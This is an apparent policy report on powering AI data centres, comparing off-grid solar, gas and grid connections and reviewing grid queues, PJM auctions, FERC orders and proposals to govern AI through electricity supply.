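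At each location they compared a grid connection with three off-grid systems: gas turbines with diesel backup, and two designs of solar farm with batteries. One solar design converts the panels' direct current (DC) into the alternating current that the grid uses. The other avoids the cost and losses of conversion by keeping the power as DC, which chips run on. An optimisation program chose the cheapest version of each off-grid system that could meet the site's full demand in at least 99 per cent of hours. They assumed that the solar systems take two years to build, gas about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state.

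Newkirk and colleagues then put a price on waiting. For every hour before the site starts, the model charges $2.40 per chip, the market rate for renting an H100, which comes to $2.1 billion a year for the whole site. The speed-adjusted cost of electricity is then:

(construction + operation + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

Both halves of the fraction cover the life of the project, and the model discounts future years at 7 per cent.

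Without the charge for lost computing, the grid is usually cheapest. Power from a DC solar system in the Permian Basin of West Texas costs 27 cents per kWh, while industrial users in East Texas pay less than 6 cents for grid power. With the charge, DC solar is cheapest in 85 per cent of locations and the grid in the other 15. If a gas plant took three years instead of four, DC solar would be cheapest in about 55 per cent of locations, gas in 35 and the grid in 9. The grid does best where it is both cheap and quick to join, as in East Texas and Georgia.

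The 85 per cent figure depends heavily on the cost of waiting. Most rental revenue normally goes to pay for the chips, so a company that has not yet bought them loses much less than the rental price of $2.40 an hour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the loss from a year's delay at under a quarter of a year's revenue, or about 55 cents per chip-hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar and the grid break even at a median of $1.61, so at 55 cents the grid would be the better choice in well over half of the country. This comparison is rough because the two models use different chips and accounting. A company with chips already in a warehouse, or one training a frontier model, might well value an hour at $2.40 or more.

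A share of locations also differs from a share of data centres, because data centres are concentrated in a few places. Researchers at the business school HEC Paris found that developers plan about 113 GW of American data centres by 2035 in only 136 counties. Those counties have more than five times as much gas-fired capacity as others, but hardly better sun or wind. For now, developers prefer places with existing power plants and lines.

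Solar may not suit the largest sites either. Horton accepts that panels and batteries could supply 100 megawatts, but argues that a one-gigawatt private network needs made-to-order high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Newkirk and colleagues found that the unit cost of solar barely changes with size, but they assumed mature supply chains for DC equipment, some of which is not yet on the market. A one-gigawatt site would also need nearly 20,000 acres of panels, or about 80 square kilometres, according to *Bidding Against Bezos*, a paper from the American campaign group Food & Water Watch. The November study treats land as available without delay.

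### Free places in a long queue

Most large developers therefore still want a grid connection, and the wait for one has grown. The median wait for an American power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Data centres have a separate queue, but they are also worse off when new plants cannot connect.

Joining the queue for a grid connection is almost free, which encourages speculative requests. Some developers request connections for the same project in several locations to see where they get the best answer. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were seeking connections in Texas, where the grid had never supplied more than 85.9 GW at once. Since 2000, developers across the country have withdrawn 72 per cent of their requests.

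A withdrawal can also force operators to repeat their studies of later projects, because those studies assumed that the upgrades required by the withdrawn project would be built. After one such restudy, the upgrade bill for a 242-megawatt wind farm that was already operating rose from $33.5 million to $99 million. Operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that developers have land, and they study projects in batches, but the backlog has continued to grow.

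Supporters of markets can fairly reply that the queue is not a market. Regulators designed it in the early 2000s, when grids had room to spare, to stop utilities from favouring their own power plants. They did not put a price on places in the queue, so a developer with an urgent project cannot buy a place from a developer with a speculative project.

That reply does not work for gas turbines, which manufacturers sell to whoever orders them. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, put the wait for new turbines at five to seven years. Kaufman (2025) described the order book of GE Vernova, the leading American manufacturer, as roughly a decade long. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with larger additions only from 2028. High prices should encourage manufacturers to expand, and some are expanding, but manufacturers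 also remember the power boom of the early 2000s. After that boom, the transformer maker ABB closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

The shortages are already delaying data centres. Bloomberg, as cited by Horton, found that only a third of the 12 GW of campuses planned for 2026 was under construction.

### High prices and little new supply

PJM tries to attract power plants through a yearly capacity auction. As SemiAnalysis explains, PJM forecasts the peak demand of a future year, adds a reserve margin, and pays plants to be available. Every home and business in the region shares the cost, which reached $14.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before.

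A nearly sevenfold price rise should have brought in new plants, but the July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for 2028–29. PJM had raised its demand forecast for that year by roughly 2,000 MW. Customers were paying much more and had so far received little new supply in return.

Analysts disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40 per cent of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres that companies expected to open in 2027 and 2028. Works in Progress puts more weight on the queue, and reports that the $14.7 billion bill would have been 63 per cent lower, at about $5.4 billion, if 30 per cent of the renewable projects stuck for five years or more had connected. According to Ostrovsky, some industry observers blame PJM's forecasts. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which has also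 attracted many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. If they are right, the increase is partly due to PJM's market design.

Crosier and colleagues offer a reason why even a well-designed market might respond slowly. They model the Texas grid with about 26 new data centres a year, arriving at random times. The average size is 0.225 GW, but the standard deviation is 1.54 GW because a few sites are enormous. The new sites add 6 GW of demand in an average year, and these figures imply a standard deviation of about 8 GW in the yearly total. A company deciding whether to order a turbine for delivery in five years could therefore see anything from rapid growth in demand to almost none. It cannot undo the investment if it guesses wrong, so it has good reason to wait.

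New plants also lower the price their owners receive. With the model's starting values, one more gigawatt lowers the average wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour by about 66 cents. The new plant brings in roughly $29,000 an hour, but a company that already owns 10 GW loses about $6,600 an hour on its other plants. Crosier and colleagues show that investment can stop when such losses outweigh the gains, even while demand is still growing. Newcomers with no plants avoid this loss, which is an argument for keeping the market open to independent builders, although they still have to guess future demand.

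When supply falls behind, the highest bidders get the power. In the model, traditional users stop buying if the average price reaches $70 per megawatt-hour, while data centres keep buying until it reaches $150. If nobody built anything for ten years, the price would roughly double to $60. Traditional users would then buy only a quarter of what they would at $30, while data centres would buy more than half. The numbers are the modellers' assumptions, but the direction follows from the cost figures above. Outbidding other users gets AI companies power sooner but doesn't necessarily add any to the grid.

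Other electricity users may not accept higher prices. Both candidates for governor of New Jersey campaigned on electricity costs in 2025, after household bills in parts of the state rose by 20 per cent. Regulators on all the major grids already cap wholesale prices because of earlier public anger. The caps protect customers but reduce the reward for building plants that run only when supply is tightest.

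### Selling places in the queue

Works in Progress proposes an auction to clear out phantom projects. Several times a year, grid operators would study a small group of projects ahead of the rest, and developers would bid for a place in the group. Three large operators, PJM, MISO and SPP, have proposed fast tracks that would choose projects by administrative criteria instead. The case for bidding is that developers know things officials do not, such as whether neighbours will object or endangered birds nest on the site. A developer worried about such problems would bid less, and one with no real project would probably not bid at all.

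Auctioning grid connections to power plants seems clearly better than a free queue. It would do less to shorten the wait for lines and turbines, because it changes who goes first without adding equipment. An auction among large customers would be more controversial, because AI companies would usually win. No factory or hospital loses billions of dollars from a year's delay. The Dutch rule avoids that outcome by putting housing and hospitals first.

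### Connecting first, upgrading later

Texas connects power plants faster by requiring less construction in advance. Elsewhere, a new plant usually waits until the utility has reinforced every line that the plant might overload at peak times. Under the Texan rule, known as "connect and manage", the plant starts as soon as it has a basic connection, and the grid operator orders it to cut output when the lines are full. Projects move through the Texan queue faster than through any other in the country, and Works in Progress credits the rule with much of that speed.

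Every organised American grid offers something similar, but developers of 87 per cent of the capacity in the queues choose the slower, guaranteed service, because plants without it cannot collect capacity payments like those in PJM's auction. Texas has no such payments and instead lets energy prices rise very high when supply is short, which is when plants earn their money. To copy the Texan rule in full, another grid would have to give up its capacity market and accept higher price spikes, which would be a hard choice after the recent bills. A smaller reform would let plants connect quickly under the flexible terms and apply for guaranteed service later. Such plants add energy for most of the year, but they may not help at the peak, when a grid with a thin reserve margin needs them most.

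### Data centres that switch off at the peak

Data centres could accept similar terms, connecting early in exchange for leaving the grid during the worst hours. Works in Progress and Ostrovsky both cite an estimate that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 per cent of their yearly consumption. That equals about 22 hours of complete disconnection, in spells of a few hours at most. Ostrovsky notes that 76 GW is close to what data centres might demand in 2030.

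The terms look very attractive to a company that would otherwise wait. Based on revenue estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 1 GW site that shut down completely for 22 hours a year would lose about $60 million annually. Starting one month earlier would earn it nearly $2 billion, enough to cover about thirty years of such interruptions. Many sites have backup generators and would not have to shut down. Those that preferred batteries could buy four-hour units for about $1,300 per kilowatt, or $1.3 billion for a 1 GW site.

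Few data centres have taken the offer, partly because most grids have given large customers only firm service, although federal regulators have begun to press for change. Training a large model also needs steady power for months, and Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be cutting their demand if that were easy. Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter that supports the idea, expects AI services to become slower and less reliable across the country on very hot days. SemiAnalysis doubts that flexibility will become the main solution and expects more companies to generate their own power.

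## The case for directing power within democratic rules

Most American grids offer data centres only firm service, and AI companies cannot change that by paying more, because regulators approve the terms of grid service. Public authorities also issue permits and decide how customers share grid costs. Some politicians and officials conclude that elected governments should steer power to AI through the rules they already control, adding land or money where that helps, while private companies decide what to build. They think a democracy can do this without a Chinese-style plan.

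Arthur Herman's *How to Win the AI War*, published in Tablet in 2023, made a general version of this case, calling for a strategy that "uses public power to unleash the private sector". By "public power" Herman meant government authority, and he did not discuss electricity, but the phrase fits what Washington has since tried to do with the grid.

Transmission lines are usually monopolies, so public bodies already influence who connects, in what order, and who pays. A government that changes those rules takes little away from any market. It is less clear whether the laws that protect other customers let a government act quickly. The United States has been testing this for more than a year.

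### The Energy Department's request

In October 2025, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to transmission lines. He relied on a 1977 law that lets the secretary propose a rule and requires FERC to act on the proposal, but FERC's five commissioners decide the outcome.

The proposal contained 14 principles, according to *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders*, a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods. One idea was to study a large load together with nearby power plants, since a plant next to a data centre can reduce the need for new lines. FERC had historically left the connection of large loads to states and utilities. The department argued that a direct link to the interstate network is part of "open access", according to the law firm White & Case. FERC already enforces this principle, which requires owners of lines to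 carry power for others on fair terms.

In April 2026, after receiving more than 3,500 pages of comments, FERC promised to act by the end of June.

### Six orders in June

On 18 June, FERC sent an order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates. None of the orders set a new rule. Under the Federal Power Act, FERC can replace an operator's tariff (its published prices and conditions) if the tariff is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. The order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), found that PJM's tariff appeared to fail this test and gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend it or explain what changes would fix it.

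FERC wanted four things from PJM's tariff:

- a clear process for applying, being studied and operating as a large load
- open accounting of the cost of grid upgrades, with a standard agreement to stop those costs falling on other customers
- new services for large loads that are willing to limit their use of the grid
- terms for power plants that serve a large load close by

PJM also had 30 days to report how it would find enough generation. It forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that.

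The order proposes to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. This definition would cover steel mills that meet those thresholds as well as data centres. FERC also told PJM to minimise disruption to deals that developers had already made or nearly finished.

Laura Swett, who chairs FERC, argued that six separate orders would bring reform faster than one national rule. But the orders have a narrower reach. McGuireWoods notes that FERC only encouraged utilities outside the six regions to propose similar changes. The orders don't cover the Stargate campus in Abilene, because the main Texas grid lies largely outside FERC's authority, or xAI's site in Memphis, which is in the territory of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA).

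Sorg and Paullin (2026) write in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC's orders fell short of the administration's wishes but put the operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, adding, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty". White & Case is less sure that dictated solutions would survive in court, because FERC built its case mostly on comments about a general rule and a judge might want evidence about each operator's tariff.

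### State authority and equal treatment

One way American law limits federal regulators is by dividing authority between them and the states. In the June orders, FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission service for large loads, including the studies that determine which upgrades a new customer needs. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), states still control the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell to a data centre, and where one may be built. FERC can therefore shorten a study, but it cannot make a state approve the site or the contract.

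The other limit is the ban on undue discrimination. A grid operator may treat two customers differently only if they differ in a way that matters to the service, such as their size or their willingness to accept power cuts. A federal tariff could be challenged if it put AI companies first because AI is strategically important, or refused them service because officials distrust AI. FERC's definition of a large load avoids this problem because it is based on megawatts and kilovolts, regardless of how the customer uses the electricity.

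Even refusing large loads on reliability grounds has proved difficult. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could turn them away until enough generation and transmission was in place. Power plant owners, data centre representatives and utilities objected that the monitor had not shown that PJM was failing, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026.

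FERC has had more success with offering customers a choice. Its December 2025 *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* covers data centres that share a site with a power plant. The data centre's supplier can take full network service, reserve a fixed amount of firm power from the grid, or reserve an amount that PJM may interrupt.

Policy Gradients' *Standby or Stand Firm* illustrates full network service with a 200-megawatt data centre that has its own 180-megawatt generator. The data centre pays for all 200 megawatts, because the grid must be able to supply that much if the generator fails. Previously it might have paid for only the remaining 20 and left other customers to cover the rest. A data centre waiting for grid upgrades can also take an interim service, which has no capacity charge but which PJM may interrupt in an emergency. Customers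 are treated differently under these options, but mostly because they have chosen different services.

### PJM's two plans

PJM was running short of power plants, so in January 2026 the White House and a group of governors pressed it to hold a special auction for new capacity by September. PJM's first timetable pointed to March 2027, and Swett said she was "a bit perplexed", according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*.

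PJM then moved faster and filed two plans in August. One was for the auction, a one-time purchase of new capacity on top of the regular yearly one. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM warned the auction's success depended on states shielding their retail customers from the cost. FERC approved only part of the plan in September, mainly over concerns about who would pay. PJM had planned to accept offers from 30 September but postponed the auction, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*.

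The other plan dealt with data centres that connect to the grid without bringing new power plants. PJM (2026) proposed that any large load starting service after 1 June 2027 should either bring enough new capacity to cover its peak demand or accept having its power cut first when supply ran short.

Bringing enough new supply would have been demanding. Under the PJM factors that CSIS reported, a data centre with a 300-megawatt peak would have needed about 385 megawatts of new gas plant or about 2,300 megawatts of solar panels. A data centre that brought no new supply would still have been connected, but PJM could have cut its power before calling on customers who had agreed to use less in return for payment. PJM would have told the local utility how many megawatts to shed, and the utility and its state would have decided how to do it. The plan included compensation for the cuts.

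PJM also wanted a registry of large loads. From 2029, it would have excluded new data centres without their own capacity from the demand figures that set the price in its regular auction, so that they would not raise household bills.

PJM presented its plan as a way to carry out the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House introduced in March 2026. Signatories promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and to pay its full cost. By August, 38 data centre companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The pledge is voluntary, but under PJM's plan, companies that ignored it would have faced a consequence.

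### The October rejection

On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan on the grounds that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, Howland reported. The commission kept only two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).

PJM had tried to avoid both objections. It left local utilities to make the cuts and called this "cooperative federalism". It also argued that new large loads were a separate class of customer, which could escape the cuts by bringing capacity. But if two identical data centres opened on the same street, one in May 2027 and the other in July, the later one would be cut first, although both would put the same strain on the grid at the peak.

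FERC's decision seems inconsistent with its approval in June of a service from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a grid in the central United States. SPP lets large loads connect early if they accept interruptions until enough generation and lines are ready for firm service. PJM cited this service in support of its own. FERC probably treated the two differently because SPP's customers choose interruptible service, whereas PJM would have imposed it on every new large load that came without supply.

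SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports that FERC's decision leaves the issue largely to the states. PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, so a common rule for cutting power to data centres first would need most of them to agree. Texas has its own grid and could write its curtailment rules alone.

### The November filings

In August, FERC (2026) recorded that PJM had asked for 90 more days to answer it on large loads and shared sites together. PJM filed on 16 November. Its new process, Fast Energization, would study power plants and large loads in a single review and cut the expected time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Developers would have to show that they were ready and put up money earlier. This time PJM left states to decide who pays,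 and they would see what each data centre's upgrades cost so that they could bill it accordingly.

PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. A data centre that applied the next day and passed through in a year would finish its study in the spring of 2028, and any construction on the grid would come after that. The faster study is still worthwhile because a year's delay costs a developer so much, but it helps only if getting turbines, transformers and lines does not use up the time saved.

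John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large business customers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that the combined process would be a "mega queue" that slows both power plants and customer connections. His concern is reasonable, because a withdrawal already forces operators to restudy other projects, and in a joint study a speculative data centre could delay a real power plant. PJM's answer is to require financial commitments earlier, which should drive out many speculative projects.

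The other operators chose different remedies. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that some focused on flexible demand, and others on cost transparency or rules for loads that bring their own capacity. FERC asked for this variety, but it leaves developers with several sets of rules to learn.

On the same day, PJM proposed a rule that would require data centres to stay connected to the grid through small disturbances. On 22 July, a routine disturbance on the transmission network led data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their own generators, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Losing that much demand at once is as dangerous for a grid as losing several large power plants.

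### Emergency orders, federal land and public utilities

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order power plants to run in an emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. That May, days before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay open. The department renewed the order through the rest of the year.

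An emergency order is quick, but it is better at keeping old plants running than at adding new ones. It also does not direct the plants' output to any particular customer, and it can be expensive. Consumers Energy, which owns most of the Campbell plant, reported a net cost of about $80 million for the first four months. FERC allowed the company to recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest.

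The Defense Production Act of 1950, another wartime-style power, lets a president move chosen orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. This could get a data centre its turbines or transformers sooner, but some other buyer would wait longer.

Federal land offers developers large sites, some of which already have high-capacity power lines. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Energy and Defense departments to lease land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to pay all the costs, bring new clean power and evaluate the national security implications of models they developed there. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one aimed at faster permits. The Energy Department then chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Developers who lease federal land don't have to search for a site, but they still have to find the electricity.

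Publicly owned utilities can decide about supply more directly. The TVA's board, which the president appoints, must approve any new load above 100 megawatts. In November 2024, it voted to let xAI draw 150 megawatts in Memphis. This may be the nearest American equivalent to a Chinese planning decision, since a government body approved power for a single AI customer. The board is also exposed to politics. In 2025, Trump dismissed several directors, leaving it without enough members to take such votes for most of the year.

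### Growth zones and gigafactories

Britain's government can favour particular places more openly, because it sets national planning policy and does not share authority over English electricity with state governments. In January 2025 it announced AI growth zones, areas where data centres get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. It looked for sites that could have at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and chose Culham, home of its fusion research laboratory, as the first zone.

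In November 2025, ministers added electricity discounts, due to start in April 2027 and reach £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. A 500-megawatt site running around the clock would save about £105 million a year at that rate. The discounts are larger in the north because wind farms there often produce more than the lines can carry south, and the grid operator pays them to switch off. A nearby data centre can use that power, but so can a neighbouring factory, which would not get the discount. The scheme therefore favours AI customers in a way an American tariff probably could not.

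The European Union has chosen to subsidise computing rather than power. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 would use €20 billion to support up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Newkirk and colleagues assumed 131 megawatts for 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would give each site about a ninth of Abilene's power capacity, though newer chips would need more power. The Commission can choose which projects to fund, but national network operators connect them, and EU law bars those operators from discriminating between customers. EU treaties also restrict subsidies that distort competition. Member states can still set priorities on objective grounds, as the Netherlands did with housing and hospitals.

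### Who pays, and who gets favours

Consumer advocates object to the American measures because they fear that households will pay for them. Advocates from five states said FERC's June order to PJM failed to settle who pays for upgrades to the shared network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC did ask for standard cost agreements. Commissioner Judy Chang said these matter because agreements that each utility negotiates separately may not be enough to protect other customers (Orrick, 2026, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*).

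Orrick reports that developers have often had to guarantee the expected cost of their energy for the first ten years under these agreements. For a 200-megawatt site running around the clock, at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, that is nearly $900 million. The guarantee protects households if the data centre never opens or leaves early, but it also favours the largest technology companies, which can provide it far more easily than a small competitor can. Protecting bill payers can therefore conflict with treating all developers alike.

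The Energy Department shares some of the advocates' concern. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a rare filing in October in which the department urged that PJM be able to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is dropped, so that the cost of new power plants falls on the customers who caused it.

The case for such tracking became stronger within weeks. PJM first planned to buy 6,800 megawatts in its special auction. By early November, after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If PJM had bought the full amount in the autumn, customers might have spent years paying for plants that the forecasts no longer justified, so the postponement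 that Swett called a mess may have saved them money.

Other critics say the government has done too little. The market monitor wanted PJM to be able to refuse requests. White & Case suggests that separate regional reforms may raise concerns about consistency and fairness between markets. Supporters of a more forceful approach can also point out that FERC's orders change how operators process requests without adding any infrastructure, whereas China's grid companies order transformers before customers arrive. Herman, by contrast, warned that a government given an oversight role over AI would use it to gain power at citizens' expense.

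Both criticisms stand. The legal limits that stopped PJM from cutting power to data centres first would also make it hard for a president to order a grid operator to give a favoured company priority. A government cannot easily loosen those limits to act faster without also raising the risk of favouritism.

### Announced and switched on

So far, governments have announced far more than they have connected.

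| Measure | Announced or proposed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's June orders | New terms for large loads in six regions | PJM's answer awaits a ruling |
| PJM's special auction | 6,800 megawatts of new capacity | Postponed; may shrink to 630 megawatts |
| PJM's fast track for power plants | Up to ten large projects a year | In force since 31 July 2026 |
| Emergency orders | Old plants stay open | Existing plants running; no new ones |
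| Federal sites | Data centres at four sites | Department's target was operation by the end of 2027 |
| TVA supply to xAI | 150 megawatts | Connected in spring 2025 |
| British growth zones | At least 500 megawatts per site by 2030 | Discounts due from April 2027 |
| EU gigafactories | Up to five in the April 2025 plan | None open |

PJM's expedited interconnection track is the most promising of the American measures for adding supply, although the developers chosen for it still need turbines. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026), FERC accepted the track because it is limited to projects that can add significant capacity quickly. It favours some power plants over others, which the law allows when the preference is based on what they contribute to the grid.

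Of the measures in the table, only the TVA's vote clearly brought new grid power to a frontier AI site. The connection took about six months from the vote, which is quick by any country's standards, but its capacity was little more than a third of the 422 megawatts of gas turbines xAI had already installed.

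## The case for and against governing AI through its electricity supply

So far, governments have mostly used their influence over the grid to get power to AI companies sooner or to keep the cost off other customers' bills. Some researchers and politicians want to use the same influence to make AI safer. A developer who needs hundreds of megawatts usually has to request them, and whoever grants the request could ask for safety measures in return.

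The idea extends an argument about chips that Sastry, Heim and colleagues made in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The group of 19, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, looked for the ingredient of AI that a government could most easily control. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and talent is hard to measure. Chips are easier to govern because they are:

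- detectable, since large clusters need big buildings and a lot of electricity
- excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it
- quantifiable, since officials can count chips and measure their performance
- made by very few companies

Electricity shares some of these properties, but only in part.

### Detecting a site from its electricity use

Sastry and colleagues listed electricity among the reasons large AI sites are easy to find. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips needed more than 25 MW, and its developer had to go through a complex permitting and power allocation process. The 1.2 GW campus in Abilene has nearly fifty times that power capacity, so the largest sites are now even easier to find.

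Small sites are different. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory worked out what a utility's records would show for sites of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Steady demand | Data centres worldwide above that demand (2023 estimates) | Other customers with similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, large hospitals |
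| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-sized American businesses |

Even at 10 megawatts, an inspector can use electricity records to list candidate sites but not to tell which of them hold AI chips. Chip sales are easier to trace to an owner than to a site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had identified the sites of only about 15 per cent. The two kinds of record work best together, because sales records are better for identifying who has compute and electricity records for finding where it might be.

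### Excluding users, measuring compute and counting suppliers

A utility can refuse to connect a data centre, or disconnect it later. Chip export controls can stop a sale, but they don't affect chips that a company already owns. Those chips still need a continuous supply of electricity to run.

Refusing to connect a data centre to the grid is a much weaker way to control AI than refusing to sell chips. The developer can turn to another grid or to gas turbines, while a company that cannot buy the best AI chips has far fewer substitutes.

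Electricity is easy to measure, because utilities already meter it for billing. But it is hard to turn megawatts into an amount of computing. Consider a site that draws 20 megawatts. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip that Newkirk and colleagues assumed, it could run about 15,000 H100s, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the site achieved 40 per cent of that for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it would perform:

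15,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is half of 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold above which a US executive order once required developers to report a model. With chips that did three times as much work per watt, the same site would reach 10²⁶ in about two months. A limit set in megawatts therefore loosens as chips improve, unless someone keeps lowering it.

Electricity differs most from chips in the number of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. No one could do that with electricity, which thousands of companies generate and a data centre can generate for itself. Most sites have only one local grid to connect to, so electricity can be a chokepoint for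 a single project, but it is much less of one for the AI industry as a whole.

### Finding out where compute is

The least intrusive way for governments to use power connections is to learn where large AI data centres are. Developers' connection requests already give grid operators most of this information. FERC's proposed definition of a large load starts at 50 megawatts, enough for about 38,000 H100-equivalents. Energy regulators could probably collect these requests under their existing powers, but they would need new authority to ask who uses the chips and for what.

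European Union rules already make operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power report their energy performance every year. In the United States, figures for AI's electricity use are largely estimates. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, Brad Carson, a former congressman who now works on AI regulation, proposed giving AI data centres their own industry code so that officials could measure their electricity use.

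A developer could lawfully stay off a register based on grid connections. If it generated all its own power, it would never request a connection. If it rented space in a shared building, the utility would see only the landlord's demand. Several small sites could also each fall below the threshold. To close these gaps, a government would have to extend the rule to private power plants and tenants.

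Most serious proposals don't depend on electricity records alone. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight detailed proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Five include power monitoring, and all five also use satellite images.

### Slowing growth

An energy regulator can delay data centre connections to protect the grid, but in a democracy the decision to slow AI's growth because of what AI might do belongs to the legislature.

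The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes certain laws. These laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the high-power server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. The energy secretary could enforce it with subpoenas and inspections.

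The bill uses electricity to help define which data centres it covers, but it stops construction, so a developer could not avoid it by generating its own power with gas turbines. The AI Now Institute's *Protect Grid Stability* recommends a yearly cap on the electricity that a utility may sell to data centres. This is weaker, because a developer with its own power plant could avoid it.

Companies could still run their existing sites under the moratorium. They might be able to install better chips there, since the bill doesn't define "upgrading". They could also build abroad, and building in the United Arab Emirates probably wouldn't delay them.

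Sanders's bill would address that problem by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that match the full list, so the ban would cover close allies from the start. It would do little to stop Chinese companies that use Chinese chips. A moratorium in one country therefore needs control of the chip supply to have much effect on AI worldwide, and even then the effect would be incomplete.

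### Attaching safety conditions

A government could also let developers build data centres but supply power only to those who accept certain rules, such as reporting large training runs or admitting inspectors. The utility would not need expertise in AI, because an AI regulator could certify compliance, much as electrical inspectors often approve a new building before the utility switches on its power. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, supplies cryptocurrency miners on different terms from other customers, which is a precedent for separating one kind of computing from another.

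American energy regulators could not impose such a condition on their own, because the ban on undue discrimination would prevent them from treating a customer differently because of its AI safety record. Congress would have to write the condition into law and decide who certifies compliance.

A developer could avoid the condition by generating its own power or by renting chips at a site that had connected before the condition took effect. Sastry and colleagues discuss a more direct rule, under which cloud providers and AI developers report large training runs. This rule would cover tenants wherever their electricity came from. The condition on power would then mainly help with enforcement, because a rich company can afford a fine but earns nothing from chips without electricity.

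### Giving priority

Giving data centres priority for grid connection rewards them for complying, instead of threatening to refuse them a connection. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* proposes a "flexibility compact", a binding version of the bargain in which data centres connect sooner if they agree to cut their peak demand. A government could add safety commitments to the same bargain.

Delay is so expensive that a developer might accept substantial inspection in exchange for connecting to the grid even three months sooner. To offer this exchange, the grid operator would need legal authority to rank customers by something other than their effect on the grid, as Dutch operators do when they put hospitals first. A regulator would also need to check that developers kept their promises.

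Offering developers priority for grid connection in exchange for accepting oversight is the hardest of these tools to abuse, because a developer can refuse and either wait its turn or build its own power plant. For the same reason, it gives the government little influence over a company determined to avoid oversight. It also depends on a shortage, since priority would be worthless if the government built enough power plants and lines to connect everyone at once.

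### Cutting the power

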